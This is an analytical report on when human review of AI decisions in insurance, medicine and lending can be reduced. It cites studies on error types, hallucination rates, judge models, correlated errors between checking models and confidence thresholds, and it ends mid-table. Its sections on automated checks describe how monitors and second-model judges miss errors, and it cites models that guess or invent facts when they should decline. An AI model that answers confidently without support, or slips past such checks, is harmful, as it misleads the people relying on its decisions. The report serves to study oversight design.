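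The best evidence that people can still add something is that their errors differ from the machine's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, mixed groups of people and models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because their different mistakes cancelled out. Wu and colleagues calculated that doctors would have scored higher than either they or the model did if they had added all of the model's suggestions to their own plans. These gains depend on the person forming a separate judgement. An adjuster who starts from the machine's finished letter may only repeat its mistake, which is a good reason to have reviewers decide at least some cases before they see the output.

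### The Swedish mammography trial

The most impressive evidence for reducing human work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial there randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening supported by an image-analysis AI system, not a language model (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to read the images before turning the marks on.

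Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings than those in the other group (61,248 against 109,692) and found more cancers (338 against 262). In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results, including what happened over the next two years. Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

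The trial's main measure was interval cancers, those doctors diagnose between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The trial provides stronger evidence that AI support did not meaningfully increase interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%, and the data rule out one larger than 18% with the usual 95% confidence.

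The trial removed the second reader from most cases, but at least one radiologist still read every examination, so it does not show that radiologists can stop reading them altogether. Jessie Gommers, the study's first author, told ecancer that it "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI".

The remaining radiologists also did work that the system, as configured, could not have done. The system gave the highest risk score to roughly 5,300 women, about a tenth of those examined, while the radiologists called back 1,110 women from the whole AI group for further tests. Recalling everyone with the top score would have brought back about five times as many. Perhaps a stricter threshold would work without a radiologist, but this trial didn't test one.

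Insurers and lenders would also struggle to repeat the measurement. Most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, so the researchers could count them. But people rarely complain about a wrongly paid claim, and a lender that refuses a good borrower never finds out that the borrower would have repaid.

### How many reviewers it takes

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each case can handle 160 in an eight-hour day. A firm with 10,000 decisions a day therefore needs 63 reviewers, before allowing for breaks, holidays and training.

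Those 500 hours of work cost $20,000 a day at $40 an hour. In the example above, reviewers correct 120 decisions but make 98 correct ones wrong, a net reduction of 22 errors. The firm therefore pays $167 for each correction but $909 for each error removed on net. That would be a low price for preventing a dangerous prescription but far too much for preventing a $50 overpayment. Each correction also costs more as the machine improves, because reviewers read the same number of files to find fewer mistakes.

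Suppose the firm hires only 20 reviewers. At three minutes a case, the backlog grows by 6,800 decisions every day. To keep up, the reviewers would have to spend less than a minute on each case. In Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025), technology policy researcher Ben Green says that human overseers in practice are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through. The 1.2 seconds per case that ProPublica reported at Cigna is an extreme example.

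AI doesn't necessarily make the reviewer faster, either. In Goh's second trial, doctors using GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case than those without it. Delay matters most when the decision is urgent. For example, a prescription renewal that waits from Friday to Monday can leave a patient without medicine for the weekend.

A firm could instead send people a tenth of its cases. Seven reviewers could then spend three minutes on each, or the original 63 could spend half an hour. Rajpurkar proposes something similar for X-rays, with the AI reading the cases on which it is confident and doctors reading the rest. The Swedish trial likewise gave the highest-risk examinations a second reader. Both arrangements put human time into the cases where it is most likely to matter, if the machine's confidence or risk score is a good guide to which cases those are.

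### Loss of skill

Reviewers learned their trade by making decisions themselves. If the machine drafts every decision, they get less practice at the work they are supposed to check, and new staff may never get any.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for growths that could become cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues of examinations that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after their clinics introduced it for other patients. The share in which they found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But if any of the drop reflects lost skill, a firm can't assume that the reviewers it tested in the first year will be as good in the third.

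Escalating only the cases a machine can't settle makes the problem worse in one respect, because reviewers no longer handle the routine cases that taught them what a normal file looks like. A firm can limit the damage by regularly giving reviewers some ordinary cases to decide unaided. It would also learn how often they are right on their own, which it can't tell from how often they agree with the machine.

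### Can review make things worse?

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they make it easier for governments to adopt bad systems. The policies let an agency use an algorithm that would be unacceptable on its own, provided a person oversees the results, even though people can't do the oversight required. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the reviewer.

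Green would also have an agency produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and let the public scrutinize both that evidence and the case for using the algorithm at all. The argument is about governments, but it applies equally to an insurer that defends an unreliable system by pointing to the adjusters who approve its output. The trials above mostly support Green's factual claim, though reviewers do catch some errors and, when the machine is bad enough, catch more than they introduce.

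Defenders of review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. It deters carelessness, because an adjuster whose name is on a refusal has a reason to take care, and managers may be slower to install a careless system if their own staff will read what it produces. They can also argue that people facing a serious decision deserve a hearing from someone who can respond to their circumstances. A homeowner may want to explain that the plumber wrote down the wrong date, and no rule anticipates every such explanation.

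Both points have merit, but neither requires a person to check every decision. Deterrence works only if somebody eventually discovers the carelessness, and random audits can do that at a much lower cost than full review. An appeal in which the homeowner speaks to an adjuster provides a hearing, which a reviewer silently reading the file does not. The argument for human review before a decision takes effect is strongest when an appeal would come too late, as it might for a patient whose clinic stops a vital drug.

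## Kinds of error, and which can be checked against a record

Software can catch only some kinds of machine error without a person's help. For example, it can compare the deductible used in a payment with the one in the policy database. But if the homeowner had smelled damp for months and told nobody, the software would have no record of that to check.

### What counts as an error

A retrieval decision is wrong if it differs from what a competent person would decide by applying the rules in force to the true facts. By this definition, a system that cites the wrong clause but pays the right amount has made a correct decision and explained it badly.

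A decision can also follow from everything in the file and still be wrong. In the water-damage claim, the plumber might have misjudged the age of the split in the pipe. A careful adjuster with the same file would have paid the $8,400 too, so the insurer shouldn't count that error against the machine when comparing it with an adjuster.

Some questions have no single right answer. The two experts in *InsClaimBench* differed on about 9% of individual judgements. On such questions, a decision is clearly wrong only if no competent adjuster would defend it.

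Sometimes a system should not decide a case. If the plumber's report is missing, the system should ask for it or escalate the claim. Paying without the report is a mistake even if the leak later turns out to have been sudden, because the same guess will be wrong on other claims.

### Where errors arise

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, traced wrong answers to the step that caused them. They built a RAG system of the kind businesses use, ran it on public sets of questions, and described 16 types of error. Seven of them are shown here with the researchers' examples:

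| Step | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting documents | A passage loses the words that show what it is about | The system failed to find out why the Philippines gets typhoons, because the passage with the answer called it "the country" |
| Searching | The search misses a relevant passage | Asked about fundraising by two companies, it found passages about only one |
| Reordering results | The system finds the right passage, then discards it | It named the wrong defendant as having the longer sentence, after dropping the passage that gave the other one eight years |
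| Writing | The model misreads a passage | It mixed up two defendants' cases, and gave one man's right to appeal in place of his sentence |
| Writing | A claim has no support | It invented a history of Parkinson's disease for a patient who had been generally healthy |
| Writing | A sum is wrong | It reported that a company had cut its liabilities by $50 million, when the figure was $30 million |
| Writing | The model answers when it should decline | It stated that a company raised no money in December 2018, though the documents didn't cover the point |

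The classification leaves out faults in the documents themselves, which matter a great deal in regulated work. These faults can make a decision wrong even when every step of the system works as designed. If an insurer's collection holds both last year's policy form and this year's, a search for "plumbing leak" may return either, because the wording is nearly identical. If nobody uploaded the homeowner's endorsement, no search will find it.

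The system answered 832 of 3,108 questions about finance, law and medicine incorrectly, or 27%. An automated classifier attributed 229 of these errors to missed passages, 207 to passages cut off from their context, and 178 to misreading. It classed only 34 as fabrications, the type of error that gets the most public attention. These counts are rough, because the classifier matched the researchers' labels for the type of error only 40% of the time. But about three quarters of the 377 wrong answers that the researchers labelled by hand had gone wrong before the model began to write.

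Leung and colleagues then split the documents at sentence boundaries and gave the model more passages. Total errors fell to 534, entirely because errors in the steps before writing fell from 560 to 246. Errors in the writing step rose from 272 to 288. Misreadings fell from 178 to 164, but fabrications rose to 53. An insurer that fixes its search will still have to check what the model writes. The researchers had deliberately left the original system untuned, so the 27% is weak evidence of how often a well-built product would fail.

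### Guessing instead of declining

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they guess when they don't know a fact. Its current test has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including health, law and business. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version. Each question has one short, exact answer, and the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The "hallucination rate" is

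wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it can be higher than the share of all questions a model gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 177 wrong and declines the other 123. Its hallucination rate is 59% (177 of the 300 questions it didn't answer correctly), but it got only about 18% of all the questions wrong.

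Rates differ widely among the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort share the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79%.

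A model that answers more questions correctly isn't necessarily better at recognising when it lacks an answer. On the original 2025 question set, where models are easier to compare, GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly and had a rate of 26%.

The models in this test couldn't consult documents or use any other tools, so the figures don't predict how often a RAG system will be wrong. They are more relevant to cases where a search finds nothing useful and the model must either decline to answer or answer from memory. Even then they are indirect evidence, because a model may behave differently when its instructions tell it to use only the passages supplied.

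In another test, GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis does give the models the complete text of the documents. The test has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of professional documents, and the relevant facts may be in tables, footnotes or exclusions (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November, Gemini 4 Neon met every requirement in 33.4% of its attempts. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes this result as in line with the best scores so far.

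That is a strict measure because each task has about 13 requirements. A model that met each one 92% of the time would meet all 13 only about a third of the time, if its failures were independent. Similarly, a claim is paid correctly only if the system gets the dates, clause, endorsement, deductible and sum right, so a small chance of error at each step can add up to a large one.

### What makes a domain structured

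A domain is structured to the extent that its facts have fixed forms and someone keeps an official record of them. An insurance policy has a number, start and end dates, a limit and a deductible, and each form attached to it has a number and edition date. Doctors and pharmacists use codes for diagnoses and drugs. Court decisions have citations, and a loan file has an income and a balance. A program can compare any of these with the value the machine used, without interpreting either.

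Artificial Analysis uses a program to mark AutomationBench-AA, in which models carry out office tasks in simulated business software. The program checks whether the final records are correct. Answers in GDP.pdf are written in prose, so Artificial Analysis uses another language model to judge whether each requirement is met, and that model can make mistakes.

A useful record must also show which version was in force on a given date. The homeowner's endorsement was added at the last renewal, so it applies to a leak this month but not to one before the renewal. A database that stores only the current policy can't be used to check a claim for the earlier leak.

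Whether an AI's answer can be checked against a record depends more on the question than on the industry. In the same water-damage file, software can look up whether the policy was in force, but not whether the damage was sudden. Records can also be wrong, as when a clinic enters the wrong diagnosis code.

### Four groups of error

For anyone deciding whether to end human review, it is more useful to sort errors by what would expose them than by the step that caused them. The water-damage claim can go wrong in all four ways:

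| Group | What would expose the error | Water-damage example |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable against a record | A stored value or a calculation | The system subtracts an old $500 deductible instead of $1,000, and pays $8,900 |
| Checkable against a text | The wording of the policy or a report | It pays for the pipe, which the policy excludes, and sends $8,650 |
| Matter of judgement | The opinion of competent people | A burst pipe runs for more than 14 days, and the system treats the ruined cabinets as excluded seepage |
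| Facts the system never had | Something outside the file | The homeowner had known about a slow leak for months, but neither the claim form nor the plumber's report mentions it |

Errors in the first group are the easiest to catch, because comparing two numbers gives the same result every time. To check a decision against a text, a person or another model has to read the text. Either can misread it, but the question is narrow, such as whether a clause covers the pipe. Matters of judgement can't be checked against a number or a text. The insurer can compare the system's decision with those of several adjusters, but if the adjusters disagree, it has to set a rule for such cases or send each one to a person.

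Checking the file won't reveal a fact that isn't in it. A human reviewer who reads only the file is therefore no better placed than the machine to catch these errors, but one who gathers new information, for example by phoning the plumber, may be.

The missing endorsement could belong to more than one group, depending on the insurer's records. In the version of the claim where a hidden leak had dripped for two months, the system retrieves only the base policy and pays, although the endorsement excludes the loss. A check against the retrieved text finds nothing wrong. But if the insurer's database lists the form numbers attached to each policy, a program can compare that list with the forms the system retrieved and find the missing one. If the agent who sold the policy never entered the endorsement, the error belongs with those caused by facts the system never had. Better record-keeping can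 therefore make an otherwise undetectable error easy to detect, which a better model can't do.

### Why a grounded answer can be wrong

Retrieved passages support a grounded answer, but they may be the wrong passages or too few. When Leung and colleagues' system was asked what sentences two defendants had received, it correctly reported that one got four years but left out the other's three-year sentence because the search had not returned it.

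The problem is worse when a decision depends on something being absent, because a citation cannot show that. One clause can show that a policy covers burst pipes, but to show that nothing else in the contract removes that cover, the system would need every document attached to the policy. Most claims payments depend on both. Likewise, a prescription should be renewed only if no recent test result makes the drug unsafe, and a case can support a legal argument only if no later ruling has overturned it.

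Models can also mistake a lack of information for evidence that something doesn't exist, as in the example of the company that supposedly raised no money. An insurance system that finds no exclusion in five retrieved passages may conclude that the policy contains none. The error would be harder to spot because the letter to the homeowner would accurately quote a real clause. Doctors using CORA had the same problem with its citations.

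Finally, a passage may be genuine but apply to someone else. This happened in the Quebec study of car insurance.

### What users found in the Quebec study

Beauchemin and Khoury tested a system that combined a search of insurance documents with OpenAI's o3 model. Participants took a short test of their insurance knowledge before using it and filled in a 21-question survey afterwards.

As the first section noted, the system invented an exclusion, and anyone could check that error against the text of Quebec's standard form. Another knowledgeable participant noticed that the system had referred to a different, very rare contract. Checking the answer against a record of the customer's own form would reveal that error. The participant who received two contradictory answers said that relying on the first would have led to a wrong decision.

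Participants' comments revealed these errors, so the study doesn't provide an error rate. Ordinary customers would probably notice fewer of them. The participants averaged 73 on the knowledge test, compared with a benchmark of 54 for Quebec's population. The less knowledgeable half were more satisfied with the system and trusted its answers about as much as the other half did.

One participant still preferred a human agent for a "complex or litigious case", and others wanted one in emotionally charged situations. The first preference fits the errors of judgement above. The second has little to do with error, since someone whose house has just flooded may want to talk to a person even if the machine would get the claim right.

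In the survey, 77% of participants said they would use such a system when buying a policy and 67% when making a claim. The question was about getting reliable answers during these tasks, so the result doesn't show how many would let a machine decide their claim. Beauchemin and Khoury, whose work a Canadian insurer helped fund, concluded that the system was not ready to serve the public unsupervised and should be able to pass people to a human expert.

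### What an average error rate hides

A low average error rate can hide the fact that most of the errors fall on a few people.

Suppose an insurer settles 10,000 claims and gets 2% wrong. The hidden-leak endorsement applies to 200 of the claims, and the system misses it half the time, which produces 100 errors. The other 100 errors are spread over the remaining 9,800 claims. The error rate is therefore 50% for customers with the endorsement and about 1% for everyone else. If the insurer then halves the errors on ordinary claims, its average error rate falls to 1.5%, but the rate for customers with the endorsement is still 50%.

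A random audit might not reveal the pattern. A sample of 100 files has a 13% chance of including no claims that involve the endorsement, and on average it will include only one of the 100 endorsement errors. An auditor who sees one such error has little reason to suspect that the system fails on half of the claims involving the endorsement. Drawing 100 files from those claims alone would make the problem obvious.

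The people affected may also have something in common. If the insurer attaches the endorsement mainly to older houses, the errors will mainly affect their owners. Here the owners gain, because the system pays claims it should refuse. But some endorsements add cover for an extra premium, and a system that missed one of those would refuse claims from customers who had paid for that cover.

General test scores have the same limitation. In the original AA-Omniscience test, Jackson and colleagues found that the top models in the six subject areas came from three different laboratories. The model with the best overall score was therefore not the most reliable in every field, and a law firm or a clinic would have needed the results for its own field.

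## Detecting errors without a person

An automated check compares a decision with something else, such as a database entry, a clause or another model's answer, and escalates the case to a person if the two conflict. Its detection rate is the share of wrong decisions it catches. Its false-escalation rate is the share of correct decisions it sends to a person. A wrong decision that gets past every check and takes effect is a *released error*.

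### Counting the errors that get through

If a share *e* of decisions is wrong and a check has a detection rate of *d*, the share of all decisions that become released errors is

*e* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose an insurer's system makes 10,000 decisions and 4% are wrong. A check with a detection rate of 80% catches 320 of the 400 errors and releases 80. If its false-escalation rate is 5%, it also escalates 480 of the 9,600 correct decisions. People therefore receive 800 cases, most of which the system had decided correctly.

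The formula assumes that people correct every error that reaches them. If they corrected only 60%, as the human reviewers did in the earlier example, another 128 wrong decisions would take effect, which is more than the check missed.

An equally good second check whose mistakes are unrelated to the first's would catch 64 of the 80 released errors and leave 16. It would also send another 520 cases to people, bringing the total to 1,320. But if the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it leaves all 80. Real checks fall between these two cases, so an insurer can't work out the benefit of a second check from its detection rate alone.

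### Fixed rules on dates, codes and limits

The simplest checks are fixed rules. Before the insurer pays $8,400 for the burst pipe, a program can confirm that the loss happened while the policy was in force, that the payment is below the policy limit, and that the system retrieved every form listed on the policy. A clinic can compare a drug code and dose with the patient's record, and a lender can recalculate an applicant's debt-to-income ratio.

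Fixed rules are very reliable on the errors they cover, but they can't correct a false input. Suppose a plumber wrote that a pipe had leaked for four weeks and the model recorded four hours. The payment would pass a rule that excludes leaks of 14 days or more. Rules work best when the values come directly from an official record instead of the model's reading of a document.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 questions without access to sources. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The rest were either the wrong provision or one that doesn't exist. Software could find every invented provision by searching an official register, but this search would miss real provisions that have no bearing on the case.

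### Policy terms written as formal logic

A more ambitious approach turns the whole policy into rules that a computer can apply. For the water-damage claim, two of them might be:

- the loss is excluded if the 14-day endorsement applies and the leak lasted 14 days or more;
- the loss is covered if water escaped suddenly from the plumbing and no exclusion applies.

Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, had a language model translate each policy into logic once. For every new case, another model extracted the relevant facts without seeing the policy, and a program called a solver worked out the result. The same facts always produce the same answer. The researchers compared this method with giving four models the policy text and asking them to decide:

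| Task | Correct when the model applied the policy | Correct with the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage fees | 1% to 38% | 61% to 100% |
| Income tax | 0% to 10% | 31% |
| Basketball salary rules | 12% to 39% | 36% to 50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95% to 96% | 93% to 97% |

The solver helped most where the policy depended on numbers, such as a bag's weight. It didn't help with workplace conduct, because the model still had to judge whether someone's behaviour was safe, and the logic only repeated that judgement. All four models were open-weight and much weaker than today's best, so the gains might be smaller with a leading model.

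The tax result suggests another weakness, which is that the rules given to the solver may be mistranslated. All four models scored 31% with the solver, although one was far smaller than the others. That suggests a fault in the translated rules they shared, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that their translations had gaps. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes the general problem that a solver given a mistranslated rule can reason perfectly and still return the wrong answer. If "14 days or more" becomes "more than 14 days", the solver will misjudge every leak that lasted exactly 14 days.

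*FOL-Proof* compares the model's translation with formulas derived from a grammatical analysis of the sentence, and discards translations that don't match. A firm can also ask an expert to check the translations. *ATA* (2025), which converts insurance terms into logic that determines whether a person is covered, compares automatic translations with ones that experts have verified. Checking a clause is much more useful than checking one claim, because the insurer reuses the clause in thousands of decisions.

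Writing the policy as logic can also expose ambiguity. In 94 of the 300 baggage cases, the solver found more than one permissible answer because the policy didn't settle which of a passenger's bags was free. The researchers added a rule to choose the cheapest answer. An insurer that found such a gap in its contract would have to add a rule openly or send those claims to a person.

### Checking each statement against its source

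Many errors are in the wording of an answer, where there is no number to compare. To find them, software can split the answer into statements, pair each with the passage it cites, and ask a model whether the passage supports it. This would catch a letter that cited the plumbing clause as a reason to pay for the pipe, which that clause excludes.

The check must test whether the passage supports the statement, not whether the answer sounds relevant. In the Colombian test, scores for relevance and correctness were negatively correlated (−0.46), so a check that rewarded relevance could have favoured less correct answers.

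Models also make mistakes when they compare two texts. In *Incremental Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) used a model to judge whether answers to simulated customer-support questions agreed with the known correct answer. It accepted all 19,062 answers that matched the correct one word for word, but rejected only 77% of the 1,077 answers that exactly copied a known wrong one. Comparing a statement with a long insurance clause is probably harder, because the clause may not state the answer explicitly.

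Even a perfect comparison would miss the endorsement that the search never found.

### Revising an answer instead of escalating it

When a check fails, the system could try to correct its answer instead of sending it to a person. But a model that revises answers can make correct ones wrong, as a human reviewer can.

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on 25,870 general-knowledge questions. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first answered from memory. Software then retrieved five passages, and the model used them to revise its draft. A larger model graded both versions. The researchers repeated this with three search methods.

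Revision corrected 9.3% to 13.4% of all drafts and changed 3.1% to 3.3% from right to wrong. In one case, the model had correctly named Anne Boleyn as Henry VIII's second wife. The retrieved passage confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and the model changed its answer to Anne of Cleves.

Revision helped overall because only 47% of the drafts were correct to begin with, but it made between 6% and 7% of the correct drafts wrong. If the same rates applied to the insurer's 10,000 decisions, of which 9,600 are correct, revising all of them would introduce more than 600 errors and fix about 100 at most. The actual rates would differ because the insurer's system has already read the documents, but revising every decision becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more accurate.

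The researchers also trained a model to predict when revision would help. It raised accuracy by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points over always revising, but still allowed 38% to 46% of the harmful revisions. In another method, the system wrote a fresh answer from the passages without seeing the draft, and a trained model chose between the two. This was about two points more accurate than choosing between the draft and its revision, and at least four points more accurate with another model family, OLMo.

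In regulated work, the system can also escalate a case when a fresh answer conflicts with the first, without having to choose between the two.

### Asking the same question repeatedly

A system can also answer the same question several times and escalate the case if the answers differ. This should catch unstable answers, such as the contradictory ones in the Quebec insurance study. The method requires some variation between attempts, because a model set to minimise randomness will tend to repeat the same answer.

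Rewording the question provides that variation. Nair and colleagues reworded each query in six ways, for example by making the customer sound cheerful or frustrated, while keeping the facts the same. One model's accuracy on baggage fees fell from 37% to 17%. If an insurer saw the amount change with the customer's mood, it would know at least one answer was wrong.

Another version of this check is to ask a model about a statement and its opposite. A model that accepts both "the leak lasted at least 14 days" and "the leak lasted less than 14 days" has made a mistake, and a program can detect it without knowing how long the leak lasted. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used such pairs to find false statements that two models both accepted. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed between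 30% and 78% of these shared errors, depending on the setting. In the rest, at least one model gave consistent but wrong answers, accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one.

The missing endorsement would usually produce a consistent error too. If every attempt uses the same search and the same incomplete set of documents, the system can give the same wrong answer ten times.

### A second model as judge

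A firm can have a second model judge the first one's work instead of asking the first model again. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on maths and programming tasks. They planted errors in the work of one agent in a team of AI agents, then counted how many each judge caught and how often the judges objected when no error had been planted.

| Judge | Maths: errors caught | Maths: false alarms | Programming: errors caught | Programming: false alarms |
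|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language model | 96.7% | 1.3% | 92.0% | 5.3% |
| Jev, a cheaper model built for simple decisions | 95.3% | 4.0% | 91.3% | 6.7% |
| Very small language model | 61.3% | 0% | 44.7% | 0.7% |

A firm that chose the judge with the fewest false alarms would have picked the worst one. If the smallest model had the same error rates on the insurer's decisions as it did on maths, it would send no correct decisions to a person but would let through 155 of the 400 errors.

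The two better judges show that automated checking can work well, at least on tasks where the judge can rework the problem. But planted errors are an easier test than a model's own errors. A firm plants errors without regard to which ones the judge is likely to miss, whereas a real error is one that a language model has already made, and another model may miss it for the same reason. To estimate the detection rate on its own claims, an insurer would have to test the judge on mistakes its own system had made.

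### How often models make the same mistake

The chance that two checks both miss an error depends on their individual miss rates and on how closely their mistakes coincide. Gorbett and colleagues give the exact relationship. If the miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, the share of errors that get past both is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The first term is the share of errors both checks would miss if they were unrelated. The second adds the errors both miss because they share weaknesses. In the insurer's example both miss rates are 20%, so the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of zero leaves the 16 errors calculated above, and a correlation of one leaves 80. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false statements and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the models' written answers. At that level,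 32 errors would get through, twice as many as with unrelated checks.

Using models from different developers may not help much. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, the correlation was 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted barely changed. It fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the verdicts and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Differences in accuracy mattered more. In the insurer's example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut released errors from 39 to 33. Leaving it at 0.36 but raising the second check's detection rate to 90% would cut them to 25.

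Larger panels of models have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By a standard statistical formula, nine judges with that correlation provide as much information as 2.2 independent ones:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

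The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same quality would have been right almost every time. The test counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. This exaggerates the problem for simpler decisions, but insurance contracts also contain such sentences.

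*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to Kohli, the study also found that on some tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would match only a third of the time. If models' errors continue to converge as the models improve, a second model will become a less independent check on the first.

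Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails on the same problem. On 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%), all 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, so pairwise figures can understate the risk that a whole panel fails. Seventeen cases are few, and the answer key may be wrong for some of them. The models may also have given different wrong answers, in which case comparing them would still have raised an alarm.

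An insurer can make its checks more independent by giving them different information. Two models that read the same five passages will both miss an endorsement that isn't among them, even if different companies built the models. The fixed rule that compares the retrieved forms with the policy database can catch the missing endorsement.

### Declining below a confidence threshold

A system can also estimate its confidence in each decision and escalate those below a threshold. With a higher threshold, the system settles fewer cases alone, but its error rate on those cases should fall, provided it is less confident when it is wrong.

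Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this trade-off on 750 clinical audits. Sixteen AI systems searched patients' records to answer questions such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a percentage for its confidence. The researchers set the thresholds on half the cases and tested them on the other half.

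Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the cases used to set thresholds, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. On the half of cases where each model was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 79.2%. To reach a target of 76% accuracy for the whole process, including human review, Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6% of cases to people and GPT-5.4 39.2%.

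For some systems, almost no confidence threshold was useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person. GLM-5.2 appeared to need the least review, at 10.9% of cases, but its result was so close to the target that the researchers couldn't rule out that it fell short.

A target of 76% would be far too low for most regulated decisions, and to reach 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to people. Chatrath and colleagues also assumed that the reviewers would be right 90% of the time, instead of measuring their accuracy. On this evidence, a model's stated confidence helps decide which cases people should see first, but is too weak on its own to justify releasing the others without review.

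### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. In the simplest version, an insurer starts with, say, 999 past claims whose right answers it knows. For each claim, it uses the system's output to score how implausible the right answer appeared. It takes the 950th-lowest score as the threshold. For a new claim, it keeps every possible answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

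The resulting set of answers has at least a 95% chance of including the right one. The system can pay the claim if the set contains only "pay", and escalates it if the set contains both "pay" and "refuse". The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, because a poor model leaves more claims with both answers, so the system escalates more of them.

The 95% applies to all claims together, and the error rate among the claims that the system settles alone can be higher. Suppose the system processes 10,000 claims and the set of possible answers omits the right one in 500. If the system settles the 6,000 claims that have only one remaining answer, and all 500 errors are among them, its error rate on those claims is 8.3%. An insurer that wants to limit that rate needs a method that controls it directly.

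Like any average, the guarantee also says nothing about particular groups, such as customers with an unusual endorsement.

Most importantly, the guarantee assumes that old and new claims are exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same mix and their order carries no information. A hard winter, a new policy form or a change in who buys the insurance can break this assumption. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also sets its threshold using cases with known answers, but explicitly claims no conformal guarantee when the data have changed. Researchers are trying to extend the method to changed data, for example in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), much of which came out of an internship at the reinsurer Munich Re.

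### A straight-through underwriting experiment

A system can also escalate a case because it lacks the facts it needs, rather than because its confidence is low. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 635 synthetic applications for small-business insurance. The system had to accept each application, reject it or refer it to a person.

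The researchers generated a 143-page guidebook of underwriting rules for 127 types of business and wrote five applications for each type. Human reviewers checked the applications and the expected decisions. In one example, a shop leases 12,000 square feet and uses half for groceries. The guidebook allows less than 5,000 square feet of groceries, so the system must work out that the shop uses 6,000 and reject the application.

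They compared three designs. One gave a single model the application and fixed extracts from the guidebook. Another added a search of the guidebook. The third, an agentic system, first judged whether the application clearly met or broke the rules. If it was unclear, the system identified the missing fact, searched the guidebook or simulated outside records for it, and checked any calculation. It referred the application to a person if the fact was still missing. The table gives each design's accuracy with GPT-5.2:

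| Type of application | Single model | With search | Agentic system |
|---|---|---|---|
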